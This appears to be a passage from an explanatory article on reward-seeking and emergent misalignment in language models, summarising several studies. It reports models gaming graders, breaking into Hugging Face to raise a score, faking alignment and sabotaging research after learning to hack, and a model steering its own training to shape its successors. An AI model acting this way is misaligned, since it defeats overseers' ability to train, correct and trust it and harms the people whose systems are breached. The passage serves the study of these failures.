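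Anthropic tested whether such awareness affects behaviour in the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a commenter on the forum version of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* quotes the results. When the researchers altered the model's activations to suppress its representation of a grader, the model earned less reward in training environments with exploitable graders, so the representation does influence behaviour. But the changes were mostly superficial, affecting habits of style and presentation that graders encourage, and the suppression didn't lead to seriously bad behaviour. The representation was also less active in deployment than in the training environments.

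Meinke, who supervised the contrastive experiments, goes further, writing that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. His example is an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. He argues that training had surely never rewarded a break-in there, so the models must have worked out for themselves that it would raise their score. Such behaviour distinguishes a reward-seeker from a system that only repeats hacks it learned in training.

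Such incidents show that some capable models pursue a high score by new means, but not that nearly all models do so across most of their work. The gap was only 2 points in the unmodified Kimi K2.5, it did not grow in Olmo, and in Anthropic's models the measured effects of grader awareness were mainly cosmetic. The Kimi and Olmo results are also inconclusive, because they may reflect documents that didn't suit those models. The claim is currently best supported for models trained heavily with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, when they work on similar tasks.

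### Hacking that spreads to other misbehaviour

Learning to hack can also change a model in ways unrelated to its score. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, they started with a model that had learned only from text, gave it hints about how to hack, and trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to hack, and at the same point in training it began to consider malicious goals, cooperate with bad actors, pretend to be aligned and sabotage research.

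Sabotaging research doesn't make a test pass, so this misbehaviour was neither part of the coding environments' selection criterion nor a way to score well on it. A more natural explanation is that the model associated cheating with being a bad character, so rewarding the cheating also strengthened that character's other traits. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern by rewarding correct answers to one set of questions, which selected a character that refused to answer others.

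An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues supports this explanation. When they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but its other misbehaviour almost disappeared. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were the same, but hacking no longer meant breaking the rules. The selection criterion therefore didn't determine on its own what kind of system training produced.

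IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude. Højmark and colleagues consider it only a partial solution. They cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026), who found that common fixes of this kind can leave the misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reproduced the experiment outside Anthropic, with mixed results. It taught models about the hacks beforehand, either through the prompt or by training them on documents. The prompted models produced the more extreme individual examples of misbehaviour, while some of the models trained on documents misbehaved more often overall. One of the worst was a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. So reinforcement learning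 can badly affect an Olmo model's behaviour when the model knows about hacks and can get reward by using them, even though ordinary training didn't make Olmo side with its grader in vigji's test.

UK AISI also compared training with and without a penalty, and found more misbehaviour without it, in runs where the model reasoned about the hack. This fits the idea that hacking leads to more misbehaviour when the model thinks about what it is doing. But results vary between set-ups, so we can't predict from the hacking alone how far the misbehaviour will spread.

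### A model that asked for negative reward

A model can also consider how training will affect it and later models. In *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model*, OpenAI describes a model that sometimes avoided behaviour during reinforcement learning because training might reinforce it. At other times it considered this and went ahead anyway, or added a warning to its answer with training in mind. It also inferred from its own behaviour what training had rewarded, and asked for its outputs to be left out of training or for an attempt to receive a negative reward.

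A model that cared only about its score on the current task would have no reason to ask for a low one, unless it expected the request to impress the grader. This model seems to have sometimes treated reward as a way to shape what it or its successors would become, as the influence-seeker described earlier does. An influence-seeker would reason this way whether its values were good or bad, and it might accept a lower reward now to preserve them.
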